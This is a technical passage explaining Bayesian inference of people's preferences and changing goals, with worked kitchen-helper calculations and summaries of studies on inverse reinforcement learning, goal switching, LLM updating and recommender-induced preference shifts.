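Stereotypes also affect language models' guesses about individual users. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote 14,000 simulated conversations in which a user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, and others were stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian users or beer with men. The researchers examined the internal activity of three open models to see what each had inferred about the user. When the user had not stated an identity, stereotyped topics led all three models to assume one, especially for gender and race. For several groups, the assumption persisted even when the user had stated a different identity at the start. Adjusting the models' internal activity moved their inferences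 back towards the stated identity. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger and newer ones may behave differently.

The study concerns inferring a user's group from their tastes, but a model making a recommendation can also infer tastes from the group. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group want tea and 40 per cent of everyone else do, and that a user's hobby raises the probability of belonging to the group from 0.5 to 0.7. The correct prior for tea is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. A model that treats its guess about the group as a fact will use 0.6. If the user has said that they do not belong to the group, the correct prior is 0.4. The error grows if the model exaggerates how much the groups differ. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action* (2025) cites research showing that models often fall back on stereotypes when a situation is ambiguous, which is when a prior has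 the most influence.

The helper also has to decide how much weight to give a language model's suggested probabilities. Suppose the model suggests 0.7 for tea, 0.2 for soup and 0.1 for salad, and the colleague then has tea once, soup three times and salad six times. If the helper treats the suggestion as worth 3 pseudo-counts, salad leads with a probability of 0.485, and tea has 0.238. If it treats the suggestion as worth 30, tea still leads with 0.55, and salad has 0.225. The right weight depends on how well the model's earlier suggestions matched what people turned out to want, so the helper has to keep a record of both.

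## Updating the distribution from what the agent does and says

The kitchen helper has only three probabilities to update, so it can calculate each one directly. But suppose a robot watches someone move around a building with 100 rooms, and each room could have any of ten rewards. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ possible reward functions, so the robot has to find the probable ones without calculating the probability of all the others.

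### Sampling reward functions

In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, Ramachandran and Amir write Q(s, a, R) for the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, if R is the true reward function. The posterior is

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × exp(beta × the sum of Q(s, a, R) over the observed actions)

They assume that the person is pursuing the reward rather than exploring, and follows the same policy throughout. Each action is then separate evidence about R, and multiplying the likelihoods adds their exponents.

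This formula omits the softmax denominators, which can differ between reward functions. In the kitchen example, it would weight tea, soup and salad by exp(2), exp(1) and exp(0) after one trip to the kettle. The posterior would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 instead of 0.587, 0.333 and 0.079. The formula also favours reward functions that give every action a higher value, although adding a constant to every value doesn't change what the agent does. Dividing each term by its denominator, as the kitchen calculation does, avoids both problems.

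Ramachandran and Amir explore the posterior with a random walk over a grid of reward functions. At each step, their algorithm PolicyWalk picks a neighbouring reward function at random and compares its posterior probability with the current one's. If the neighbour is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is only 80 per cent as probable, the walk moves there with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. Over a long walk, the share of time spent in each region approximates that region's posterior probability. The algorithm needs only ratios of these probabilities, so it doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all the reward functions.

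In one version of the kitchen example, w is the weight the colleague puts on having something hot, with a uniform prior on a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The likelihood of a trip to the kettle is 0.5 at w = 0.5 and 0.599 at w = 0.6. The walk always accepts a move from 0.5 to 0.6, but accepts the reverse move with probability 0.5/0.599 = 0.835. It therefore spends more time at high values of w, and its average position is 0.66, compared with a prior mean of 0.5.

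Calculating Q takes most of the computation, because a new reward function may call for a new plan. PolicyWalk keeps the best policy for the current rewards and revises it only if some other action becomes better under the new ones. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the basic method may still have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. Their sampler instead proposes action values and derives the rewards from them. This takes much less computation, because the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of what follows. They report that their method scales better than PolicyWalk and also works when states are continuous.

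Sampling also preserves alternatives that a single best estimate would lose. In one of Ramachandran and Amir's examples, an expert keeps choosing an action that leads at random to one of three states. The expert might be trying to reach any of the three, so the posterior over reward functions has several peaks, and the most probable reward function represents only one of them.

### Combining words and actions

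If the list of goals is short, the observer can keep one weight for each goal and multiply it by the likelihood of each new action under that goal. It can then discard the record of the action, because the weights contain everything relevant.

The helper updates on what the colleague says in the same way. Suppose the colleague asks "Is there any milk?" after walking to the kettle. If the helper thinks that someone making tea would ask this with probability 0.3, and anyone else with probability 0.05, the probability of tea rises from 0.587 to 0.895. The probability of soup falls to 0.085 and that of salad to 0.020.

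*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) tested such a model on animations of a person and a robot in a maze. The person wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and gives the robot an instruction at the start. For each gem, the program finds the best joint plan and picks out the steps the robot would need to hear about, such as unlocking a door. It then uses the language model GPT-3 to calculate how probable the instruction is given those steps. After that, it updates the weight on each gem with every move the person and the robot make.

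In one maze, the person can reach the green gem without help but asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The program immediately lowers the probability that the person wants the green gem. It also lowers the probability for the red gem, because someone who wanted that gem would have asked for the nearer red door. The blue and yellow gems both remain likely until the person's later moves distinguish between them.

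The researchers showed 20 animations to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal.

| | At the start | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Program, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Program, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

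The instruction provided most of the early information, and the actions resolved the remaining ambiguity. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.965 with the judgments of people who saw the instructions, and this fell to 0.87 when the program ignored the instructions. The program treats the pair as a single agent with a shared plan, so it doesn't have to model what each believes about the other. It also assumes that people describe the most efficient plan, and Ying and colleagues noticed that a person standing idle for a few steps could distort its inferences.

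Instructions can also reveal preferences that apply beyond the current task. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes an agent that books a series of flights for one user. After each request, it updates a distribution over how much the user cares about price, carrier and other features, so that it can later choose among new flights without instructions.

### How beta affects the speed of learning

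All these methods need a value for beta. The table shows what the kitchen helper would conclude with four values of beta, starting from a uniform prior.

| Beta | Probability of tea after one trip to the kettle | Trips to the kettle before tea exceeds 0.9 | Probability of tea after three trips to the kettle and one to the fridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.415 | 11 | 0.487 |
| 0.5 | 0.487 | 6 | 0.578 |
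| 1 | 0.587 | 4 | 0.560 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 4 | 0.038 |

Raising beta from 0.25 to 1 cuts the number of trips from eleven to four, but raising it further to 3 leaves the number at four. A colleague who wants soup goes to the kettle half the time whatever beta is, so each trip to the kettle can at most double the odds that a colleague wants tea rather than soup.

A high beta also makes the helper overreact to slips. After three trips to the kettle, a helper with beta = 3 gives tea a probability of 0.888. One trip to the fridge then lowers it to 0.038, because the helper expects a colleague who wanted tea to make that trip only once in 400 times. With beta = 1, the same trip lowers the probability from 0.844 to 0.560.

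The helper can instead treat beta as unknown. If it starts with equal probabilities for the four values in the table, then after the three trips to the kettle and one to the fridge, it assigns tea a probability of 0.48. The probability that beta is 3 falls from 0.25 to 0.11, because a very reliable colleague would rarely have gone to both places.

### Mistakes with a pattern

The softmax rule assumes that mistakes are random and so tend to average out over many observations, but systematic mistakes don't. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and regrets it. With each cigarette, an observer using the softmax rule would become more confident that this person wants to smoke.

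One common source of such mistakes is hyperbolic discounting, which in Evans and colleagues' model multiplies the value of a reward delayed by time t by 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1 and t in days, $80 in eight days is worth 80/9 = 8.89 today, and $70 in seven days is worth 70/8 = 8.75, so the person plans to wait for the $80. A week later, $70 now is worth 70 and $80 tomorrow is worth 40, so the person takes the $70. A naive agent does not foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does and may avoid the temptation.

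Evans and colleagues apply this to Bob, who can eat at a salad bar, a noodle shop or either branch of a doughnut chain. If Bob eats a doughnut, an observer who allows only for random error will infer that he likes doughnuts best. But if the doughnut shop is on the way to the salad bar, he may have set out for a salad and given in to temptation. His route is evidence about which happened, since someone who had wanted a doughnut from the start would probably have gone to the nearest branch.

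To use this evidence, the observer needs a distribution over complete descriptions of Bob. Each one specifies his preferences, his beliefs about the world, how steeply he discounts the future, whether he foresees his own changes of mind and how noisy his choices are. The observer simulates Bob's decisions under each description to calculate the probability of his route, then applies Bayes' rule. The posterior is a joint distribution over preferences and biases, although some combinations may fit his behaviour equally well.

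The helper can account for false beliefs in the same way. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.2 to the colleague wrongly thinking the salad is next to the kettle. With beta = 1, a colleague who wants salad and has this belief goes to the kettle with probability 0.881 instead of 0.119. Averaging over whether the colleague has the false belief gives salad a likelihood of 0.272. After one trip to the kettle, the probability that the colleague wants salad is 0.164, about twice the 0.079 that the helper would calculate if it ignored the possible false belief. The probability that the colleague has the false belief also rises, from 0.2 to 0.274.

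*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models mistakes at three levels. An agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear" with lettered blocks. It may plan only a few steps ahead, or it may make a move it didn't intend. Because the possible plans are too many to list, the program uses a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of weighted guesses about the agent's goal and plan (300 in the first experiment) and updates them as the agent acts.

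In that experiment, 18 people watched an agent use up a key on its way to a red gem and lock itself out. As soon as the agent opened the first door, people saw that it wanted the red gem, even though it could no longer get there. The program made the same inference, but a softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach, because it assumed that the agent had planned the whole route. Over 16 animations, the program's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with people's judgments, higher than the softmax model's. The program did slightly worse than the softmax model when the agent had taken only a few false steps.

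### Agents that want to be understood

The colleague has so far ignored the helper. But someone who wants help may choose an action partly to inform the helper, which researchers call pedagogic behaviour. An observer that interprets actions as deliberate signals is called pragmatic.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much an observer can lose by ignoring such signals. In its example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, with two already stacked and two left to place. A low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the low shape and puts a block at the side.

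An ordinary robot assumes the person is not thinking about the robot. Someone who wanted the tall shape would also put a block at the side half the time, so this move can at most double the odds of the low shape. If the robot's prior for the low shape was below 1/3, its posterior stays below 1/2, and it puts the last block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side. Either way they end up with the tall shape, and the person cannot get the low one, however reliable the robot thinks they are.

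Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot adds one round of reasoning by modelling a person who knows how an ordinary robot would respond. If that person wants the tall shape, they will put a block on top, because a block at the side might lead the robot to put another one there. If they want the low shape, they will put a block at the side. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that the person wants the low shape.

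Suppose the prior for the low shape is 0.2. After a block at the side, the ordinary robot's posterior cannot exceed 0.33. If the imagined ordinary robot has a beta of 1, the pragmatic robot's posterior is 0.31 when the person's beta is 1, 0.71 when it is 5 and 0.95 when it is 10. This works only if the imagined robot's choices are slightly random. If it always acted on its best guess, nothing the person did could lead to the low shape, and the person would have no reason to prefer either move.

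Solving an assistance game usually means planning over every distribution the robot might come to hold, which takes far too long. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives a fully rational pair the best possible joint strategy if every goal has its own signal and signalling leaves the person no worse off. The calculation then takes about as long as planning for known goals. The kitchen example does not meet the first condition because the colleague has three possible goals and only two first moves. If salad were ruled out, the kettle could signal tea and the fridge soup.

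But a colleague who wants soup and isn't thinking about the helper may still go to the kettle, and a pragmatic helper would then make tea. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers raised this concern, but reply that a pragmatic robot responds more readily to what people do, which gives people more control over the result even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. That is an advantage only if people discover what their actions signal to the robot, and the two-shape example did not test this with human participants.

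### Rivals with something to hide

Negotiators have a reason to hide their preferences, since revealing how much they want something can raise its price. In 2008, Koen Hindriks and Dmytro Tykhonov proposed a Bayesian method for inferring an opponent's preferences from its offers. Each hypothesis specifies how much weight the opponent gives each issue and how its satisfaction depends on the outcome. The method assumes that negotiators begin by asking for nearly everything they want and then concede gradually. A hypothesis becomes more probable if it implies that the opponent's successive offers are declining in value to the opponent at about the expected rate.

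Suppose two colleagues are bargaining over who gets the kettle at four o'clock and who washes up. One first demands the kettle and no washing-up, then offers to wash up in exchange for the kettle. If this colleague gives the kettle a weight of 0.8 and avoiding the washing-up a weight of 0.2, the second offer is worth 0.8 to them. If the weights are reversed, it is worth only 0.2. An observer who expected the second offer to be worth about 0.9 to them, with a standard deviation of 0.3, would raise the probability of the first set of weights from 0.5 to 0.935.

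Ten issues can be ranked in over 3.6 million ways, so Hindriks and Tykhonov also developed a version that learns about each issue separately. A more basic difficulty is that the likelihood doesn't account for any motive to mislead. A rival who doesn't mind washing up could pretend to hate it, then agree to do it in exchange for something valuable, and the method would treat the pretence as evidence of a real dislike.

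To allow for bluffing, the observer needs a model of what the rival thinks the observer will infer. Suppose the kitchen helper is competing with a rival for the last tea bag. The helper thinks there is an even chance that a rival who wants tea will bluff, and that a bluffing rival will go to the fridge with probability 0.881. If the rival goes to the fridge, the helper assigns a probability of 0.27 to the rival wanting tea, whereas a helper that did not suspect a bluff would assign 0.08. But if the rival knows that the helper suspects a bluff, going to the fridge becomes a less useful way to hide its goal, and it may change tactics again.

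In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi set out the interactive POMDP, a general framework for reasoning about another agent's preferences and beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a sequential decision problem in which an agent cannot see the full state of the world and keeps a distribution over it. The interactive version includes the other agent's preferences and beliefs in that state. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on up to a chosen level. After each move, the observer must work out, for each set of preferences and beliefs the other agent might have, what that agent would have done, what it would have seen and how it would have updated its own beliefs.

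The computation required grows exponentially with the number of levels of reasoning. With 10 possible models at each level, three levels require solving about 10³, or 1,000, planning problems. The rival may also observe things the observer can't, so the number of beliefs it might hold grows with every round. In practice, researchers limit the number of levels and models, which leaves the observer vulnerable to a rival that reasons one level further.

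### Language models as updaters

A language model can take in choices, requests and other evidence without anyone writing down a hypothesis set. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models update correctly on such evidence. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user may have a strong or weak preference in either direction, or none, which gives 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers measured how often the model correctly predicted the user's choice among new sets of flights.

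The models were compared with a program that starts from a uniform prior over users and applies Bayes' rule exactly. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, which would be 33% for guessing. The people in the study took the assistant's role for 48 of the simulated users.

| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
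| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57 | 76 |
| Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |

Most of the untrained models improved little after the first round, and extending the task to 30 rounds did not help. Training on the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, although many of the early guesses were wrong. Each guess was a reasonable conclusion from the evidence so far, whereas a correct answer in the first round was partly luck. Training on the guesses also helped with tasks outside the training data, raising Gemma's accuracy after the last round from 37 to 66 per cent for hotels and from 54 to 73 per cent for shopping with real product descriptions.

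Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people choose flights for themselves. The untrained models did well from the first round but did not improve. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) explain in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, and many people do. The trained models outperformed the exact Bayesian program with these users, whose choices did not always match their stated preferences. The program made no allowance for this, so, like a kitchen helper with a very high beta, it could rule out someone's true preferences after one inconsistent choice.

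*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examined how the trained versions of Gemma make recommendations. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84 per cent of the time, and the version trained on correct answers 69 per cent. The researchers then altered the models' internal activity to insert a particular belief about the user, and scored how well the recommendations changed, or stayed the same, as that belief required. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 0.77 and the other scored 0.52, close to chance. Both versions contained information about the user's preferences, but only the one trained on Bayesian guesses clearly used it to make recommendations.

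These models date from 2024 and 2025, and reasoning before answering has since made a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models from several families and release years and found that they updated inaccurately without reasoning. With reasoning modes on, their updates were better calibrated, and all of them came substantially closer to the best possible results on tasks that depended on those updates.

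Other tests show that problems can remain over longer interactions. In *BayesBench* (2026), seven open-weight models inferred hidden facts, such as what type of film viewer a user was, from evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models were better at this, but their predictions were still poorly calibrated, and in a coin-tossing task they could become too confident. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that two methods of inferring a simulated user's taste in summaries beat the baseline after one round but did not improve significantly after that. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates in strategic games became less Bayesian as the interaction went on. In early rounds, beliefs read from the models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated.

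*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could infer real people's preferences from records of their daily lives. The researchers collected 28 to 44 days of activity logs from 42 people, covering food, work, shopping and other parts of life. They filled gaps in the logs with synthetic events, some of which contained indirect clues to the person's preferences. They gave the logs to 54 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had to predict each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about preferences. Guessing would score 25 per cent on average. The best model scored 55.0 per cent from the logs alone, and 73.2 per cent when it also had a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers.

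Unlike the flight task, this test has no exact Bayesian program to show how much a perfect observer could learn from the same logs. Some of the missing 45 per cent may reflect poor inference, and the rest may concern preferences that the person's behaviour over those weeks never revealed.

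## Allowing for goals that change

Every update so far has assumed that the colleague wants the same thing throughout. Suppose the colleague goes to the kettle twice and then to the fridge three times. A helper that assumes a fixed goal will settle on soup, the only goal that fits trips to both places. But a colleague who wanted tea, found the tin empty and decided to make a salad would have made the same trips.

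Behaviour can change for several reasons, and the helper needs a different model for each. The colleague may switch from one momentary goal to another, as with the empty tin. Their preferences may drift, as when someone who loves tea goes off it over several months. Their preferences may also stay the same while circumstances change. For example, a colleague who has always liked tea on cold days and salad on hot ones will behave differently in July. Or the helper may change the colleague's preferences, for example by serving soup so often that the colleague comes to like it.

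### Moving probability between goals

A helper that allows for switches updates in two steps. Before each new action, it moves some probability between the goals. After the action, it multiplies by the likelihoods and rescales, as before:

predicted(g) = sum over g′ of P(g | g′) × previous posterior(g′)

posterior(g) ∝ P(action | g) × predicted(g)

Here P(g | g′) is the probability that a colleague who had goal g′ now has goal g. In the simplest version, the colleague has a 0.1 probability of redrawing the goal at random from the three before each trip after the first. The predicted probability of a goal is then 0.9 times its previous probability, plus 0.1 × 1/3. A redraw can produce the same goal, so the probability that the goal changes is 0.067 per trip.

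Before the third trip, for example, tea has a probability of 0.734. The first step lowers this to 0.9 × 0.734 + 0.033 = 0.694 and raises salad from 0.019 to 0.050. The colleague then goes to the fridge, which has a likelihood of 0.119 under tea, 0.5 under soup and 0.881 under salad. After rescaling, the probability is 0.325 for tea and 0.173 for salad. The table compares this helper with one that assumes a fixed goal. Both start from a uniform prior and use beta = 1.

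| Trip | Fixed: tea | Fixed: soup | Fixed: salad | Switching: tea | Switching: soup | Switching: salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Kettle | 0.587 | 0.333 | 0.079 | 0.587 | 0.333 | 0.079 |
| 2. Kettle | 0.746 | 0.240 | 0.014 | 0.734 | 0.247 | 0.019 |
| 3. Fridge | 0.402 | 0.543 | 0.054 | 0.325 | 0.502 | 0.173 |
| 4. Fridge | 0.130 | 0.739 | 0.130 | 0.087 | 0.542 | 0.372 |
| 5. Fridge | 0.031 | 0.739 | 0.230 | 0.022 | 0.436 | 0.542 |

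The switching helper ranks salad first after three trips to the fridge, while the fixed-goal helper would need six. The gap widens with a longer record. After ten trips to the kettle, the fixed-goal helper would need 26 trips to the fridge to rank salad first, and the switching helper would need two.

The switching helper learns faster, but it does worse when the goal really is fixed. Its probability for tea levels off at about 0.95 however often the colleague goes to the kettle, because it always allows for a change of goal since the last trip. It also overreacts to detours. If the colleague goes to the kettle ten times and then fetches milk from the fridge, its probability for tea drops from 0.947 to 0.596, while the fixed-goal helper's stays at 0.986.

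The switching helper can also use later trips to revise its estimate of what the colleague wanted earlier. On the second trip, it gave tea a probability of 0.734. After all five trips, its estimate for the second trip is 0.329 for tea, 0.513 for soup and 0.158 for salad. Soup becomes more likely because wanting soup all along would account for all five trips without any switch. After five trips, a fixed-goal helper gives tea the same probability, 0.031, for every trip.

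If the colleague's goals drift slowly, the helper should change its distribution in smaller, steadier steps. A helper that describes the colleague by w, the weight on having something hot, can widen its distribution over w slightly each day. A helper that counts past visits can similarly shrink the old counts. Suppose the colleague has tea on twenty visits and then salad on ten. With one pseudo-count per goal, plain counting gives tea a probability of 0.636 and salad 0.333. If the helper instead multiplies the recorded counts by 0.9 before adding each new visit, tea gets 0.323 and salad 0.597.

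Neither method is right for a colleague whose preferences depend on the weather. Suppose it has been hot for weeks and the colleague has gone to the fridge every day. On the first cold day, the switching helper assigns probability 0.18 to a trip to the kettle. A helper that has learned "tea when it is cold, salad when it is hot" from earlier seasons assigns it probability 0.88. This helper needs a record of the temperature but no switching. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish general preferences, which a person carries across situations, from goals, which arise in a particular situation.

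### How people judge a change of goal

Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished one errand and started another. Their maze experiments compared models based on each explanation.

The fixed-goal model treats every detour as noise. The switching model allows the goal to change after any action. The subgoal model assumes one final goal but allows for a stop on the way. A simple heuristic is to assume that the agent probably wants whatever it has just moved towards. This is the switching model with the switching rate set to 1, so actions before the last one don't affect the inferred goal.

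The researchers ran three experiments. In the first, described earlier, people judged the agent's current goal on 99 different partial paths. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and rated what the agent had wanted at a marked point earlier on the path. In the third, 23 people watched an agent take up to four paths to the same place and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments, corrected for the greater flexibility of the more complex models.

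| Model | Current goal | Goal at an earlier moment | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Switching | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last action | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-action heuristic did almost as well as the switching model in the first experiment because most of the paths pointed to one goal throughout. Their predictions differed when the agent passed up a gap in the wall that led more directly to goal B, then took a few steps that suited A and B equally. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the heuristic uses only the latest step, so it gave the two goals about equal probability. If the next step clearly led to B, people changed their minds at once, whereas the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

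In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models failed for the same reason as the fixed-goal kitchen helper. They gave one answer for the whole path, while people's answers varied from point to point.

The third experiment reversed the ranking of the models. Some agents made a detour through the same empty square on every trip, whichever side they started from, and people came to expect the detour from a new starting point too. They expected it more strongly when the detour was longer and when they had seen more trips. They did not expect it when a wall explained the bend in the path, or when the bends had no square in common. The fixed-goal model always predicted the shortest route. The switching model treated each stop as a change of goal, so it predicted further arbitrary changes instead of another stop at the same square.

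The helper therefore also has to decide which kind of change to expect, and Bayes' rule can help. Baker and colleagues calculated the joint probability of all the paths in each experiment under each model. The switching model gave the paths the highest probability in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third. In each case, the same model also best matched people's judgments. People may have worked out the right kind of explanation from the animations themselves. But the researchers designed the paths, so the results show how people interpret changes of direction, not how often real agents change their goals.

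### How often to expect a switch

The best-fitting switching rate was 0.25 in the first maze experiment and 0.65 in the second, although both used the same mazes and paths. Baker and colleagues suggest that looking back was harder, that their instructions made the agents sound less predictable, and that asking about earlier goals may have led people to expect changes. A designer therefore can't assume that a rate from one task holds in another. Rates also depend on the unit of time, since a step in a maze is much shorter than a trip across a kitchen.

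The simplest option is a constant switching rate. With a rate of 0.1, the colleague redraws the goal every ten trips on average. If the designer doesn't know the rate, the helper can treat it as another unknown, as it did with beta. The five trips in the table are 1.6 times as probable with a rate of 0.1 as with a fixed goal, so a helper that started with even odds would give switching a probability of 0.62. It would need many more trips to determine whether the goal switches.

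Another option is to let the rate fall over time. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a rule from data compression that redraws the goal with probability 1/(t + 1) after action t. The probability is 1/2 after the first action and 1/100 after the ninety-ninth. In the kitchen, after the five trips, this rule gives salad a probability of 0.700, soup 0.280 and tea 0.019, because redraws are frequent early on.

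The rule's advantage is that it penalises an unchanging goal only lightly. Over 100 actions, it gives a prior probability of 1/100 that no redraw occurs. A constant redraw rate of 0.1 gives about 1 in 34,000, so the helper puts far less weight on a single goal that explains every action. The rule's disadvantage is that it makes switches increasingly rare, with about four redraws expected in the first hundred actions and only 2.3 more in the next nine hundred. That may suit one visit to the kitchen, but not a colleague who changes their mind as often in their tenth year as in their first.

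Orseau and colleagues tested the switching rule on a simulated triangle that appeared to head for one balloon and then turned towards another. They measured surprise as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the whole path. Surprise was 92.1 for the fixed-goal model, 30.3 with the switching rule, and 64.5 for a model of the triangle as a mechanical device with no goals. An observer that ignored switching would therefore have concluded that the triangle wasn't pursuing a goal at all.

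The third option is to learn the timing of switches from data. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) reviews three earlier attempts. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (Ashwood et al., 2022) lets the reward function vary smoothly over time, which suits drift but blurs sudden switches. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (2024) uses a Markov chain, in which the chance of a switch depends only on the present goal, so it cannot represent a colleague who becomes more likely to give up on tea each time the kettle fails to boil. SWIRL (2025) adds recent history by treating each sequence of recent positions as a separate state. In a maze with 127 positions, two steps of history already produce 127² = 16,129 states.

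PRISM replaces the first step of the filter with a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the history and outputs a probability for each goal. PRISM then multiplies these probabilities by the softmax likelihoods and rescales the results. It alternates between estimating which goal was active at each step and using those estimates to improve the network and the reward functions.

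Sheng and colleagues first tested this on a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. Each time the agent meets a barrier, a hidden counter c rises by one, and the agent changes its goal with probability 0.15c, up to a limit of 0.9. PRISM explained the behaviour best, and the Markov-chain method did almost as well. PRISM's estimates of the two reward functions were only slightly better than the Markov-chain method's. A method that assumed a single reward function gave better estimates than both for the agent's original goal, but worse ones for the goal the agent adopted when frustrated.

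They then used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a dark labyrinth, where water was available at most once every 90 seconds. With three goals, which the researchers interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring, PRISM had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out data, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This means that PRISM assigned a typical probability of 0.52 to each move the mice made, and SWIRL 0.48. However, the network's input at each step includes the move itself, so the score may overstate how well PRISM would predict a move in advance.

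The data did not determine the number of goals. The score kept improving as the researchers added goals, reaching −0.52 with six. They chose three partly because the results were easy to interpret. In recordings of people operating robot arms, four goals gave recognisable phases: approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the extra goals mostly captured brief adjustments of the gripper. PRISM also needs complete recordings before it starts, so a kitchen helper could use it to study last month's visits but not to follow a visit in progress.

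### Which past actions still matter

The kitchen filter treats each trip as a fresh choice, but many tasks build on what has already happened. If someone chops vegetables and mixes a dressing for a salad, then decides to make a stew instead, the chopping still counts towards the new goal but the dressing no longer matters. After a switch, the helper has to work out which earlier actions are useful for the new goal.

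*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a robot that cooks alongside a person. The robot keeps up to three candidate sets of the person's past actions and adds each new action to all of them. It then checks whether each set could have come from a recipe in its memory. If at least one could, the robot assumes the person may still be following the same plan. If none could, it infers a change of goal and searches for a smaller set that fits together with the latest action. It drops the most specialised actions first, because an action that appears in many recipes is more likely to be useful for the new one.

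The robot also tries to make the person's next move more informative. It does the steps that many of the remaining recipes share, such as fetching a common ingredient, and leaves the person the steps that distinguish between those recipes.

The researchers tested the method on 30 recipes. Each recipe could be the first goal and any of the other 29 the second, which gives 870 pairs. A simulated person either kept one goal, switched once at a random moment, or switched once and also made a mistake at 10 per cent of steps. The researchers mainly compared the method with a recursive Bayesian filter that Jain and Argall published in 2018, which is the two-step filter from the kitchen example applied to the latest action in the recipe.

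When the simulated person kept one goal, both methods stopped making wrong guesses at about the same point, roughly halfway through. When the person switched, the new method identified the second recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the new method retains relevant actions and also steers the person towards revealing ones, while the filter only observes. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian methods don't have to be passive. A filter could also retain the relevant history if its likelihoods depended on which ingredients were already in the bowl.

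The researchers also tried both methods on a physical robot, with one of them as the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait at the same point in each run. With the new method, the robot detected the change when the cook put yogurt in the glass instead of the blender, and it then fetched oatmeal and added fruit. With the filter, the right recipe did not return to the robot's top three guesses until the final step. A single run with a cook who knows the purpose of the test is more a demonstration than an experiment. The method also requires a complete list of recipes, strict turn-taking and actions that nobody repeats, so it would not work for the colleague who keeps returning to the kettle.

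### When the observer causes the change

If the helper serves soup every day, the colleague may come to like soup more as a result. The filter can represent this only if the probabilities in its first step depend on what the helper did as well as on the colleague's previous goal.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a program could learn such probabilities. A recommender system chooses a list of items, the user picks one, and both the list and the choice may affect what the user wants next. The researchers trained a neural network on past lists and choices to output a distribution over each user's next preferences. They could then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a recommender that had not yet been deployed. The method assumes that the designer knows how preferences lead to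 choices, and it works best if the training data comes from many different recommenders.

Users' preferences would change somewhat anyway, so the designer also needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences that users would develop if the recommender picked items at random, and call the resulting changes natural shifts. They then compare how much users value the recommended items under their actual preferences and under the baseline preferences. A large difference suggests that the recommender has made people like what it offers.

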